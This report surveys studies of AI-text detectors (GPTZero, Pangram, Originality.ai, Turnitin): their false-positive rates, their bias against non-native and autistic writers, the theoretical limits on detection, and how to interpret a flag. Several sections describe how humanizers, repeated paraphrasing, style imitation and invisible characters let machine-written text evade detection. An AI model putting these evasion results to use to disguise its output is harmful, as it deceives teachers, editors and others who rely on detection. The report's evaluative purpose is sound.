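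Thirteen of the tools flagged none of the nine documents that people had written in English. The exception, GPTZero, flagged three of them and six of the nine machine-translated documents, giving it a false-positive rate of 50%, the highest in the study. In all nine cases, it reported that the text "may include parts written by AI". Weber-Wulff and colleagues counted this verdict as a false accusation because they thought a typical teacher would act on it. The 50% rate therefore depends on counting an uncertain verdict as a flag and machine-translated text as human.

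### A larger test in 2025

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago used far more text. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, half of them from novels, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of similar length. They ran all the passages through three commercial detectors and an old open-source one.

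The table gives the percentage of human passages that each commercial detector wrongly flagged.

| Human passages | Average words | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Blogs | 199 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| News | 460 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Résumés | 790 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Novels | 967 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

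The detectors missed little machine-written text at the same thresholds. Restaurant reviews were the hardest to detect. GPTZero missed an average of 4% of the machine-written ones, Originality.ai about 3% and Pangram under 1%. All three caught every machine-written résumé.

These figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds that worked best for each genre on the test passages themselves. They did so because the companies don't disclose their own thresholds through their programming interfaces, but someone checking a new text can't do the same. With a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1.9% of the machine ones on average. GPTZero flagged 0.7% and missed 1.4%. Originality.ai flagged only 0.1% of the human passages but missed 19% of the machine ones, including 37% of those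 by Claude Opus 4. Its scores separated the two kinds of text well, but the best threshold for novels was only 0.003.

The detectors did worse on passages of under 50 words. GPTZero missed up to 14% of any one model's blog posts, and Pangram up to 3%. There seem to have been only nine news passages of this length by Claude Opus 4, of which GPTZero missed four (44%) and Pangram two (22%). Akinode (2025), who works for Pangram, notes in *Third-Party Pangram Evaluations* that the company has since stopped giving verdicts on texts this short.

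Some of the short machine passages were also poor tests. In one example from the paper, Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write jokes about people with dwarfism. Catching a chatbot's refusal is little evidence of how well a detector would do on a machine-written blog post.

Jabarian and Imas also compared the detectors at equal false-positive rates. They set a cap, such as 0.5%, moved each detector's threshold until it met the cap, and counted the machine passages it then missed. The table shows the percentage of passages missed, as a range across the four language models.

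| Cap on false positives | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.8 to 23.0 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| 1% | 0.2 to 2.9 | 0.4 to 13.7 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

GPTZero went from missing all the machine passages to missing almost none because about 14 human passages, 0.7% of the total, shared its highest possible score. No threshold could exclude them without excluding all the machine passages too. The paper concludes that only Pangram can meet a cap of 0.5% and still detect machine text. For GPTZero, at least, that conclusion depends on those 14 passages and on how the researchers obtained its scores.

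### GPTZero's objection

GPTZero's interface returns several scores for each document. In *GPTZero Tops Accuracy on Chicago Booth Benchmark in 2026*, the company objected that the researchers had used the average of the sentence scores instead of the probability for the whole document. The paper's appendix confirms that they used the average. The objection is reasonable, since an average over sentences can differ considerably from a judgement of the whole text.

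The company then reran the test with its December 2025 model. By its count, GPTZero wrongly flagged one of the 1,992 human passages and missed 52 of the 7,968 machine-written ones (0.7%). Pangram also wrongly flagged one human passage and missed 85 machine-written ones (1.1%).

The re-run is GPTZero's test of its own product. It used the correct field but also a newer model, so it is unclear how much of the earlier error came from the field. Pangram's verdicts appear to date from the original data collection, in which case GPTZero compared its new version with a competitor's old one. The results for Originality.ai cover only about two-thirds of the passages. In any case, a difference of 33 misses in nearly 8,000 texts is too small to matter to most users. The re-run does suggest that GPTZero's failure at the 0.5% cap was not a lasting weakness of the product.

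### Imitations of particular authors

In June 2026, Epoch AI tested the same three companies' detectors on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, all dating from before 2022. The passages came from 99 well-known authors, split equally among bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

The machine passages came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model first read five passages by one of the authors and wrote a new passage in the same style, on a subject of its choice. It then answered a plain request on the same subject, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", with no author to imitate. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain passages. Epoch AI used each detector's own verdict at its default setting.

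| Errors | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain machine passages missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| All imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations of fiction missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations of blogs missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations of scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detectors almost always caught text that the models wrote without an author to imitate. When a model was shown five samples of an author's writing, which takes no special software or skill, the two best detectors missed one passage in ten, and about one in four for scientific writing. Gemini imitated scientists most successfully, with Pangram missing 16 of its 33 passages and GPTZero missing 12. Originality.ai had the most trouble with GPT-5.5's scientific passages, missing 13.

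The three detectors together missed only one plain scientific passage in 297 verdicts, so the difficulty came from combining the scientific genre with the samples, not from the genre alone. A scientific style may have fewer personal features to copy than a novelist's, which would let a model imitate it more closely, but the test doesn't establish the reason.

The miss rates also depend on how "mixed" verdicts are counted. Epoch AI counted them as misses, since no passage had two authors. If it had counted them as detections, Pangram would have missed 6% of the imitations and GPTZero 9%. A teacher who saw "mixed" on an essay would probably look more closely, so the lower figures may be fairer for that purpose.

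Zero errors in 495 passages doesn't mean that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the passages are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^{495}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/495}\approx 0.6\%$$

So a detector that wrongly flags six human texts in a thousand would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect result. At that rate, a university that checks 50,000 essays a year would wrongly flag up to 300 of them.

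Even that limit is too low, because Epoch AI took five passages from each author. If a detector misjudges one passage by a writer with an unusual style, it may well misjudge the other four. In the extreme case, where all five always get the same result, the test amounts to 99 independent observations and can't rule out a rate of 3%.

In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 16 of 165 fiction passages, which made up most of its 19 false positives; two others came from blogs and one from scientific writing. In the Chicago test, it flagged only 0.3% of the novel excerpts. The Chicago test used older novels and a specially chosen threshold, while Epoch AI used published short fiction and the default verdict. A false-positive rate reported for "fiction" may therefore not apply to all fiction.

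### Whose writing detectors wrongly flag

Students writing in a second language are among the people with most to lose from a false positive. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, through seven detectors. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of them as machine-written, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

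The researchers attributed the gap to limited vocabulary, which gives writing low perplexity. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

The researchers also tested the explanation directly. When they asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average share that detectors flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%.

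This is good evidence that word choice caused many of the seven detectors' errors, but weaker evidence about second-language writers in general, because the TOEFL essays came from a single Chinese educational forum and the comparison essays were written by children for a different purpose. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already old. The 61% figure is for detectors from early 2023, so it is not a reliable estimate for a different product in 2026.

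Turnitin responded by testing its own detector. According to Chambers and Kelley's *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (2026), the company found a statistically significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, its recommended minimum length. This result comes from the vendor, but it is plausible because short texts give a detector less evidence. A difference may still exist in longer texts, even though it wasn't statistically significant.

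Independent work from 2026 used more data but did not test the leading commercial detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 open detectors on 135,389 texts by non-native writers, obtained from a professional editing service, and on the versions that native-speaking editors had corrected. About 105,000 of the texts dated from 2018 to 2022, so people had almost certainly written them. The table shows the percentage of these older texts that some of the detectors flagged.

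| Detector | Original | After professional editing |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Binoculars | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Correcting non-native English reduced false positives for MAGE but increased them for Fast-DetectGPT. The increase would be unexpected if non-native English were the main cause of false positives. Editing removes mistakes and odd phrasing, to which language models assign low probability, so the corrected text can be easier to predict. Liang and colleagues had instead asked for richer vocabulary, which made the text harder to predict. Detectors may therefore respond in opposite ways to these two methods of making text sound more native.

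The study can't measure bias against non-native writers, because it has no comparable texts drafted by native speakers. It also has no machine text, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored a perfect 0%. The rates near 100% probably reflect unsuitable thresholds, and Park and colleagues warn against taking the absolute figures at face value. One of the researchers works for the editing company.

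Autistic writers have also reported false accusations, and some attribute them to a formal or formulaic style. Chambers and Kelley compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums with similar personal stories. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of those from the general forums. Because posts from the autism forums tended to be shorter, the researchers repeated the test on posts cut to 300 words, and the gap remained, at 1.7% against 1.2%.

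That is five extra flags per thousand posts, from a 2019 detector built to recognise a model that hardly anyone uses now. The researchers couldn't confirm who was autistic, and some of the posts date from after ChatGPT's release, so a few may have been machine-written. Perplexity doesn't explain the difference, because it was about the same in both groups. Two other researchers, Gegg-Harrison and Quarterman, tried several popular detectors on their own writing. According to Chambers and Kelley, the pair got far more false positives than the vendors advertised and suspected that their neurodivergence was a factor, but their sample was small.

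These studies give good reason to expect that detectors falsely flag some groups of writers more often than others, but they don't show how likely the 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin are to flag an honest essay by a second-language or autistic student.

### Why published error rates disagree

The results for GPTZero range from excellent to terrible, although every row in this table describes a product with the same name.

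| Test | Human texts | What counted as a flag | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber-Wulff and colleagues, 2023 | 18, half of them machine-translated | "May include parts written by AI" or stronger | 50% |
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | 1,992 in six genres | Average sentence score above 0.5 | 0.7% |
| GPTZero's own re-run, model of December 2025 | The same 1,992 | Any label except "human" | 0.05% |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | 495 by established authors | "AI" or "mixed" | 0% |

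The improvement in the last column probably comes partly from a better detector, but the texts and the definition of a flag also changed. Only a test of old and new versions on the same texts could show how much each contributed. Companies can also update a detector without notice, so a published rate may describe a version that is no longer available.

A detector's false-positive rate can depend heavily on whether the label "mixed" counts as an error. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that, on admissions essays from before ChatGPT, GPTZero and Pangram both had very low false-positive rates for the label "AI", but Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted. A vendor can truthfully advertise the rate for "AI" alone to a school whose teachers will also act on "mixed".

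Technical choices can matter even more. At a threshold of 0.5, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged 95% of the human passages in the Chicago test but only 1.7% of Chambers and Kelley's Reddit posts. Genre can hardly explain the whole gap, since the Chicago passages included personal blogs. The detector gives each text a "real" score and a "fake" score that add up to 1, so swapping the two would turn a false-positive rate of 5% into one of 95%. Nobody has shown that this happened, but until someone explains the gap, neither figure is a reliable measure of the detector's false-positive rate.

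Detectors with different names may run the same program. Chambers and Kelley tried a second free detector on the web and got the same scores as from OpenAI's, rounded to two decimal places. The website was apparently running OpenAI's 2019 program under another name, so a user who consulted both would not have got an independent second opinion.

A detector may also have been trained on similar texts. The Chicago passages came from public collections of reviews, news, blogs, résumés and novels. GPTZero says it trains on data from each of the domains it tested, though not explicitly on these passages. More than half of the human documents used to train the first versions of Pangram were reviews. Low error rates on such material may not carry over to a lab report or a trainee nurse's reflective essay.

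Most of these researchers used human texts from before ChatGPT, so their samples leave out every student too young to have written essays in 2022. When a detector flags a newer, supposedly human essay, it may be wrong, or it may have correctly detected undisclosed AI use. To measure the false-positive rate for people writing now, researchers would have to watch them write.

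## Error rates on edited, paraphrased and disguised text

Many people hand in their own draft reworded by a model, or a model's draft disguised by a humanizer. Detectors give very different results on these two kinds of text, and people disagree about whether flagging the first kind is a mistake.

### Abstracts polished by a model

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (August 2026), Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested the effect of AI editing. They took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made three new versions of each: one refined from the abstract alone, one refined with the full article to consult, and one written anew from the article alone.

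The researchers ran every version through Pangram and GPTZero and counted a text as flagged if it scored 0.5 or more. They then put the texts through a commercial humanizer, Undetectable AI, and tested them again. The table gives the percentage flagged.

| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 14.9 | 8.9 |
| Refined | 64.4 | 37.6 | 80.1 | 48.5 |
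| Refined with the article | 80.1 | 45.4 | 82.1 | 51.2 |
| Newly written from the article | 97.4 | 84.3 | 97.3 | 85.1 |
| All three Gemini versions, humanized | 1.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

None of the 306 older originals was flagged, so the false-positive rate on such abstracts is probably below 1%. The rates for recent originals are harder to interpret because some of their authors may have used a model.

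To refine an abstract, Gemini was prompted to rewrite it "to sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes, which goes beyond proofreading. An author who only used a model to correct grammar would probably face a lower risk, but the study didn't test this.

The rates also differed between disciplines. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent originals in chemistry, 9.6% in computer science, 24.1% in political science and 26.6% in theology. GPTZero's rates ranged from 1.1% in chemistry to 15.2% in both political science and theology. Authors in some fields may use models more. Vocabulary may also be part of the reason, since abstracts with more long and academic words tended to score higher, but that correlation pools originals with rewrites, and neither detector flagged an older original in any field. The rates alone don't establish how many of the flags are correct.

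### Which result is the error

Karr and colleagues didn't know who had really written each abstract, so they used proxy labels, counting the originals as human and Gemini's versions as machine text. The second label is debatable for a refined abstract, because Gemini only reworded the author's claims. If a refined abstract were labelled as the author's work instead, flagging it would be a false accusation, and failing to flag it would no longer be a miss.

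Which of the two detectors does better depends on whether the rule allows AI polishing. Pangram flagged 197 of the 306 older abstracts after AI had refined them, and GPTZero flagged 115. If the rule forbids all AI rewriting, Pangram does better, because it missed 109 abstracts and GPTZero missed 191. If polishing is allowed, every flag is a false accusation, so GPTZero does better.

Pangram may have scored these texts correctly, because scores in the Pangram 3 series estimate how much a model contributed to a text, and Gemini had reworded every one of these abstracts. Pangram separated the older originals from their refined versions with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for GPTZero. Where the rules permit such rewording, it is a mistake to treat the score as evidence of misconduct.

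Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than evasion with a humanizer. But in their appendix they warn that it would be a "category error" to compare the flag rate on refined abstracts with the miss rate on humanized ones as if both belonged to one table of errors. The comparison also varies both the author's honesty and the use of a humanizer, and a humanizer helps honest and dishonest authors alike. Without one, the share of older abstracts that Pangram flagged rose from 0% to 64% to 97% as Gemini's contribution increased. With one, nearly everything passed, and each detector flagged less than 4% of the refined abstracts.

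### Human and machine drafts under the same rewrite

Detectors that measure predictability miss most human text that a model has reworded. For the ARB benchmark of July 2026, Perrone and Romano had four open models rewrite 1,800 human texts (news articles, stories and web pages), with instructions to keep the meaning and change the wording. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that each of three detectors flagged at a false-positive rate of 1% on the originals.

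| Detector | Machine text | Machine text, rewritten | Human text, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2 | 78.3 | 30.8 |
| Binoculars | 93.5 | 83.0 | 15.1 |
| RADAR | 66.8 | 64.6 | 12.2 |

Rewriting machine text with the same model did little to hide it from detectors. After a similar rewrite of human text, the detectors left most of it unflagged, so their high accuracy on generated essays is a poor guide to how they treat human essays polished by a model. AUROC partly obscures this problem, because Fast-DetectGPT still scored 0.874 on rewritten human text while flagging less than a third of it at the strict threshold.

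The benchmark counts an unflagged rewrite as a miss. The same figures also show a risk for writers whose schools allow polishing, because rewording raised the chance of a flag from 1% to 15% with Binoculars and to 31% with Fast-DetectGPT.

Perrone and Romano caution that the models changed the human texts more than the machine texts, with average edit distances of 0.60 and 0.35 on a scale where 0 means identical. This seems unlikely to explain the low detection rates, since almost none of the human texts were flagged before editing and heavier rewording should have increased that number. Pangram flagged refined abstracts at a much higher rate, so the results don't apply to every detector.

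### Altering the human texts as well

Most robustness tests alter the machine texts and compare them with unaltered human texts. Shill and Nandi altered both kinds of text in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (October 2026). They ran nine open detectors on two existing collections, with each threshold set to flag about 1% of unaltered human texts. The table shows the percentage of human texts that each of five detectors flagged in the first collection.

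| Detector | Unaltered | Misspelled | Paraphrased by a model | With invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 98 |
| Binoculars | 1 | 0 | 14 | 62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-Neo | 1 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| RADAR | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

Invisible characters don't change how a text looks to a reader, but they change the tokens a detector receives. In the second collection, the log-probability detector flagged all 1,440 human texts that contained them. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of these texts with GPT-Neo as its scoring model but 99.9% with a pair of Falcon models, even though the Falcon models made it more accurate on clean text. Removing the characters before scoring is an easy fix, and it brought the log-probability detector's false-positive rate back to 1%.

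A test that altered only the machine texts would have hidden this failure. The log-probability detector's AUROC was 0.752 on clean text. It rose to 0.996 when only the machine texts contained invisible characters, and fell to 0.576 when the human texts contained them too, because the detector was responding to the characters rather than to authorship. In the first collection, 22 of the 99 combinations of detector and alteration appeared to improve detection under the usual method of altering only the machine texts, but none did once the human texts were altered in the same way.

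The false positives on paraphrased text matter more to honest writers, because no cleaning step can undo a paraphrase. Binoculars' 14% is close to the 15% in ARB, although the texts and rewriting models differed. Shill and Nandi also cite Saha and Feizi, who found that the word-rank method GLTR flagged 6.8% of human texts before light editing by a language model and 40.9% after it.

Detectors also made errors on short texts that had not been reworded. RADAR flagged 61% of human texts as machine-written when the researchers cut them to 50 words. Both collections date from 2024, and the study included no commercial detector, so the exact rates may not apply to current products.

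### Rewriting that makes text easier to detect

Rewriting a text doesn't always hide that a machine wrote it. In a March 2026 study, Baidya and colleagues had a small open model rewrite 200 machine-written answers from each of their two collections to sound more human, first lightly and then heavily. They scored the results with five trained classifiers.

Light rewriting raised the AUROC in nine of the ten combinations of classifier and collection. The researchers report an increase in all ten, but their table shows one classifier falling from 0.990 to 0.951. They attribute the increase to the rewriting model adding its own stylistic patterns to those of the first model. Heavy rewriting lowered the AUROC below its original value in eight of the ten combinations, though usually not by enough to make the classifiers useless. RoBERTa's AUROC, for instance, fell from 0.990 to 0.962 on ChatGPT's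 answers.

Some gains, such as RoBERTa's rise from 0.990 to 0.991, are too small to mean much with 200 texts. Baidya and colleagues also did not rewrite the human texts, so the classifiers may have become better at recognising the rewriting model without becoming better at separating people from machines. Shill and Nandi's results on paraphrase support this suspicion. A paraphrasing model raised the AUROC of five of their nine detectors, yet all nine caught fewer machine texts at a fixed threshold. For example, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while the share of machine texts it caught fell from 74% to 68%.

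Repeated paraphrasing can lower detection rates much further. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) passed machine-written news passages through a paraphraser up to five times. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share caught by OpenAI's larger GPT-2 detector fell from 100% to 60%, and the share of watermarked passages caught by their watermark fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. The panel of expert readers caught every article that GPT-4o had paraphrased sentence by sentence, but those articles had been paraphrased only once.

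### What humanizers do to detection and to facts

After Undetectable AI humanized the Gemini abstracts, at least 96% of them evaded both Pangram and GPTZero. The rank correlation between the two detectors' scores also fell from above 0.7 to below 0.2, which means there was little agreement on which texts were suspicious. Consulting a second detector would therefore have helped little.

That success rate describes one tool, at one setting, against two detectors. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard on which 11 commercial humanizers had each rewritten 33 machine-written texts. Seven commercial detectors gave each rewrite a probability of being human-written. The humanizers' averages ranged from 0.13, for Undetectable AI, to 0.96, so a humanizer that works in one study can fail in another. The detectors may have become better at recognising Undetectable AI's output,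 or the texts and settings may have made the difference.

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the rewrites preserved the facts. Their program extracted numbers, names and passages in quotation marks from each source text and checked whether they reappeared in the rewrite. Twenty of the 33 texts contained such items. Depending on the tool, 35% to 65% of those 20 had at least one item changed or missing.

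Quotations account for much of this. No tool kept more than four of the 15 quoted passages word for word. Nine of the 15 were things like sample sentences for a cover letter rather than reported speech, so rewording them does little harm. With quotations left out, the tools altered a number or a name in 11% to 58% of the documents, and ten of the 11 tools did so in at least a fifth.

The checking program sometimes flags harmless changes and sometimes misses real ones. It counted a change from "two decades" to "twenty years" as an error. It missed a rewrite that changed advice to rest two to three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text. AI systems, not people, validated the program, and the second of them upheld 26 of the 31 alterations it examined. Twenty documents per tool are too few to rank the tools reliably,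 but the overall problem is too common to come from checking errors alone.

A tool may be able to evade detection without damaging facts. Tools that evaded detection better tended to preserve less, but the correlation of −0.46 had a margin of error that included zero. Undetectable AI was the least successful at evading detection, yet it altered something in 55% of the documents. In the Notre Dame study, the same tool lengthened the texts from an average of 180 words to 229, and Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the texts kept their meaning.

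An open humanizer did better on prose from US federal agencies, keeping at least 97% of the numbers and names. It also had opposite effects on different detectors. Wang and colleagues had models rewrite 92 human passages in a deliberately stereotyped chatbot style, then humanized the results.

| Detector | AUROC before humanizing | AUROC after humanizing |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 |
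| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 |

Humanizing made the text harder for the prompted model Jev to recognise and easier for the two predictability detectors, which had started near chance. On the 38 passages from 2026, the two detectors' AUROCs before humanizing were 0.39 and 0.37, which is worse than chance, so they tended to rate the stereotyped chatbot prose as more human than the originals. Wang and colleagues don't know why, but they ruled out differences in line breaks as the cause.

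### A limit on every possible detector

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that the overlap between human and machine text limits how well any detector can perform. This limit would remain even if better engineering could repair all the failures above, as it might.

The total variation distance, $V$, measures the overlap between machine and human text. It is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the chance that a machine text falls in the set and the chance that a human text does. $V$ is 0 if people and machines write every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never write the same text.

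The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its true-positive rate can't exceed its false-positive rate by more than $V$. If $x$ is the false-positive rate, the true-positive rate is at most $x+V$, and it can't go above 1. The area under that line is the highest possible AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC}\le\int_0^{1-V}(x+V)\,dx+V=\frac12+V-\frac{V^2}{2}$$

For $V=0.2$, the limit is $0.5+0.2-0.02=0.68$, and even the best possible detector would catch at most 21% of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. For $V=0.9$, the limit is $0.5+0.9-0.405=0.995$, close to a perfect 1, but the detector could still miss 9% of machine texts at the same false-positive rate.

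The proof holds for any two kinds of text, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that $V$ shrinks as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with artificial sequences of three tokens and with GPT-2. Larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human text on a simplified measure that sorted the vocabulary into five groups. However, GPT-2 is a base model, and post-training moves a model's prose away from human writing, so a more capable chatbot may not have a smaller $V$.

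Test results can show that $V$ is large. Pangram flagged 97.4% of Gemini's newly written abstracts and none of the older originals, so $V$ between those two groups must be at least about 0.97, allowing for sampling error, and the theoretical limit did not prevent accurate detection in that case. The low detection rates after humanizing don't show that $V$ is small, because a better detector might still find a difference. People can also try to reduce $V$ by having a model imitate a particular writer, as in the Epoch AI test, where the two best detectors missed about a tenth of the imitations.

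### Why more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection can still be possible when $V$ is small for one text, if the checker has many texts from the same source. Their example is a social media account, where someone can examine hundreds of posts before deciding whether a bot runs it.

Suppose a feature appears in 60% of machine-written posts and 40% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. For a single post, $V$ is 0.2. If a checker has 25 independent posts from one account and flags the account when at least 13 have the feature, it would catch 85% of bots and wrongly flag 15% of people, which raises $V$ to 0.69. With 100 posts and a cut-off of 51, it would catch 97% of bots and wrongly flag under 2% of people, and $V$ would be about 0.96.

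In general, the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of $A$ is at least of the order of

$$n\sim\frac{1}{V^2}\log\frac{1}{1-A}$$

If $V$ halves, the checker needs about four times as many samples. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a simple classifier, whose AUROC rose from 0.73 on one text to 0.97 on two. Existing detectors also did better on longer passages. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but accuracy still improved with length.

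The two results are compatible. The formula for the limit also applies to long texts and to collections, which have a larger $V$, although a survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), criticises the limit for ignoring the length and number of texts. The disagreement is over how much text a checker will have. A moderator may have an account's whole history, while an admissions officer may have one short essay.

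The optimistic result also depends on strong assumptions. It concerns the best possible detector, which uses the exact probabilities of a person and a machine writing each text. No real detector has these probabilities. All the samples must also come from the same source, so the result doesn't cover a student who generates one essay in five. In the simplest version, the samples must be independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to related samples, such as sentences on one topic, but detection then requires more of them.

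Both theories also assume that text comes from either a person or a machine, and a reworded draft fits neither category. Even when a student writes every essay unaided, the essays are not independent samples of human writing, because they share that student's habits. If a detector mistakes the student's style for a chatbot's, collecting more essays could make the wrong verdict look more certain.

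## What a flag proves and how institutions act on it

Someone who has to judge one flagged essay needs to know how likely it is that a machine wrote it. That probability depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, the share of checked essays that are machine-written, just as it does for a suspicious word.

### From error rates to a probability

Call the base rate $b$, the true-positive rate $t$ and the false-positive rate $f$. Correctly flagged machine texts make up a share $tb$ of everything the detector checks, and wrongly flagged human texts make up a share $f(1-b)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged text is machine-written is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

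$$P(\text{machine}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{t\,b}{t\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and that 1,000 of 10,000 essays are machine-written. It flags 900 of the machine-written essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so about 91% of its flags are right. If only 100 of the 10,000 essays are machine-written, it flags 90 of them and 99 human ones, so only about 48% of its flags are right. The table repeats the calculation for a detector that also catches 90% of machine texts but wrongly flags only one human text in 10,000.

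| Share of texts that are machine-written | Flags that are right, $f=1\%$ | Flags that are right, $f=0.01\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 90.0% |

People often confuse the share of machine texts that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are right. In an example from *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a detector catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half the essays are machine-written, 95% of its flags are right, but if only 1% of the essays are machine-written, 16% of its flags are right.

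Pangram claims a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000, the lower of the two in the table, according to The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would require testing about 30,000 human texts with no flags. Epoch AI's perfect result on 495 passages is compatible with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At that rate, if one text in a hundred were machine-written, only about 60% of flags would be correct.

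*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts were also counted as flags. If 1% of the texts checked were machine-written, a rise from 0.1% to 1%, for example, would cut the share of correct flags from 90% to 48%. An average rate may also understate the risk of a false flag for a particular writer, such as someone writing in a second language.

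Nobody knows the base rate of AI writing in a given class or magazine, but the number of flags gives a rough idea. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) describes how Pangram checked 310 guest columns from three leading American newspapers and labelled 10 as at least 80% AI. With a false-positive rate of 1%, Pangram would mislabel about three human columns, so about seven of the ten flags would be right. With a rate of 0.01%, all ten would probably be right.

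Even a correct flag doesn't establish misconduct where the rules let students polish their work with AI. The University of Kentucky warns its teachers that a score can't show whether a model generated a paragraph or tidied up one the student drafted.

### Second opinions and repeated checks

A second detector helps most if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Two independent detectors with the rates above would both flag 81% of machine texts and only 0.01% of human ones. At a base rate of 1%, a double flag would be right 99% of the time, compared with 48% for a single flag. The 99% would fall to 62% if the second detector also flagged half of the human texts that the first one wrongly flags, and to 48% if both detectors made exactly the same mistakes.

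Some pairs of detectors seem to err independently on human text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an open Pangram model and Binoculars on 1.77 million human-written English web pages. Both wrongly flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. These numbers also imply that at least one of the two detectors wrongly flagged more than 5% of the pages. Their misses on machine text were moderately correlated (0.27 and 0.18 in two collections), so two "human" verdicts are weaker evidence than they would be if the misses were independent. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their estimates because its results on machine text were not independent of the open Pangram model's.

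This pair combines a trained classifier with a predictability score, and detectors of the same type may share more errors. In the TOEFL study by Liang and colleagues, seven detectors flagged 61% of the essays on average. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same essay in at most about three of the 91 cases, but they did so in 18.

Checking the same writer repeatedly increases the chance of at least one false flag. If the false-positive rate is 1% and the errors are independent, a student who hands in 40 honest essays during a degree has a $1-0.99^{40}$, or 33%, chance of being falsely flagged at least once. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 0.4%.

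The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same habits of style run through all of a student's 40 essays. If a detector wrongly flags half of the essays by 2% of honest students and none by the rest, its average false-positive rate is still 1%, but each student in that 2% gets about 20 false flags.

### What universities do with scores

Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added an AI detector in April 2023. Vanderbilt University complained in *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) that Turnitin had given it less than 24 hours' notice and no way to switch the feature off. Using Turnitin's claimed false-positive rate of 1%, the university estimated that the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers Vanderbilt submitted in 2022. It disabled the detector in August 2023, also citing Turnitin's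 failure to explain how it worked.

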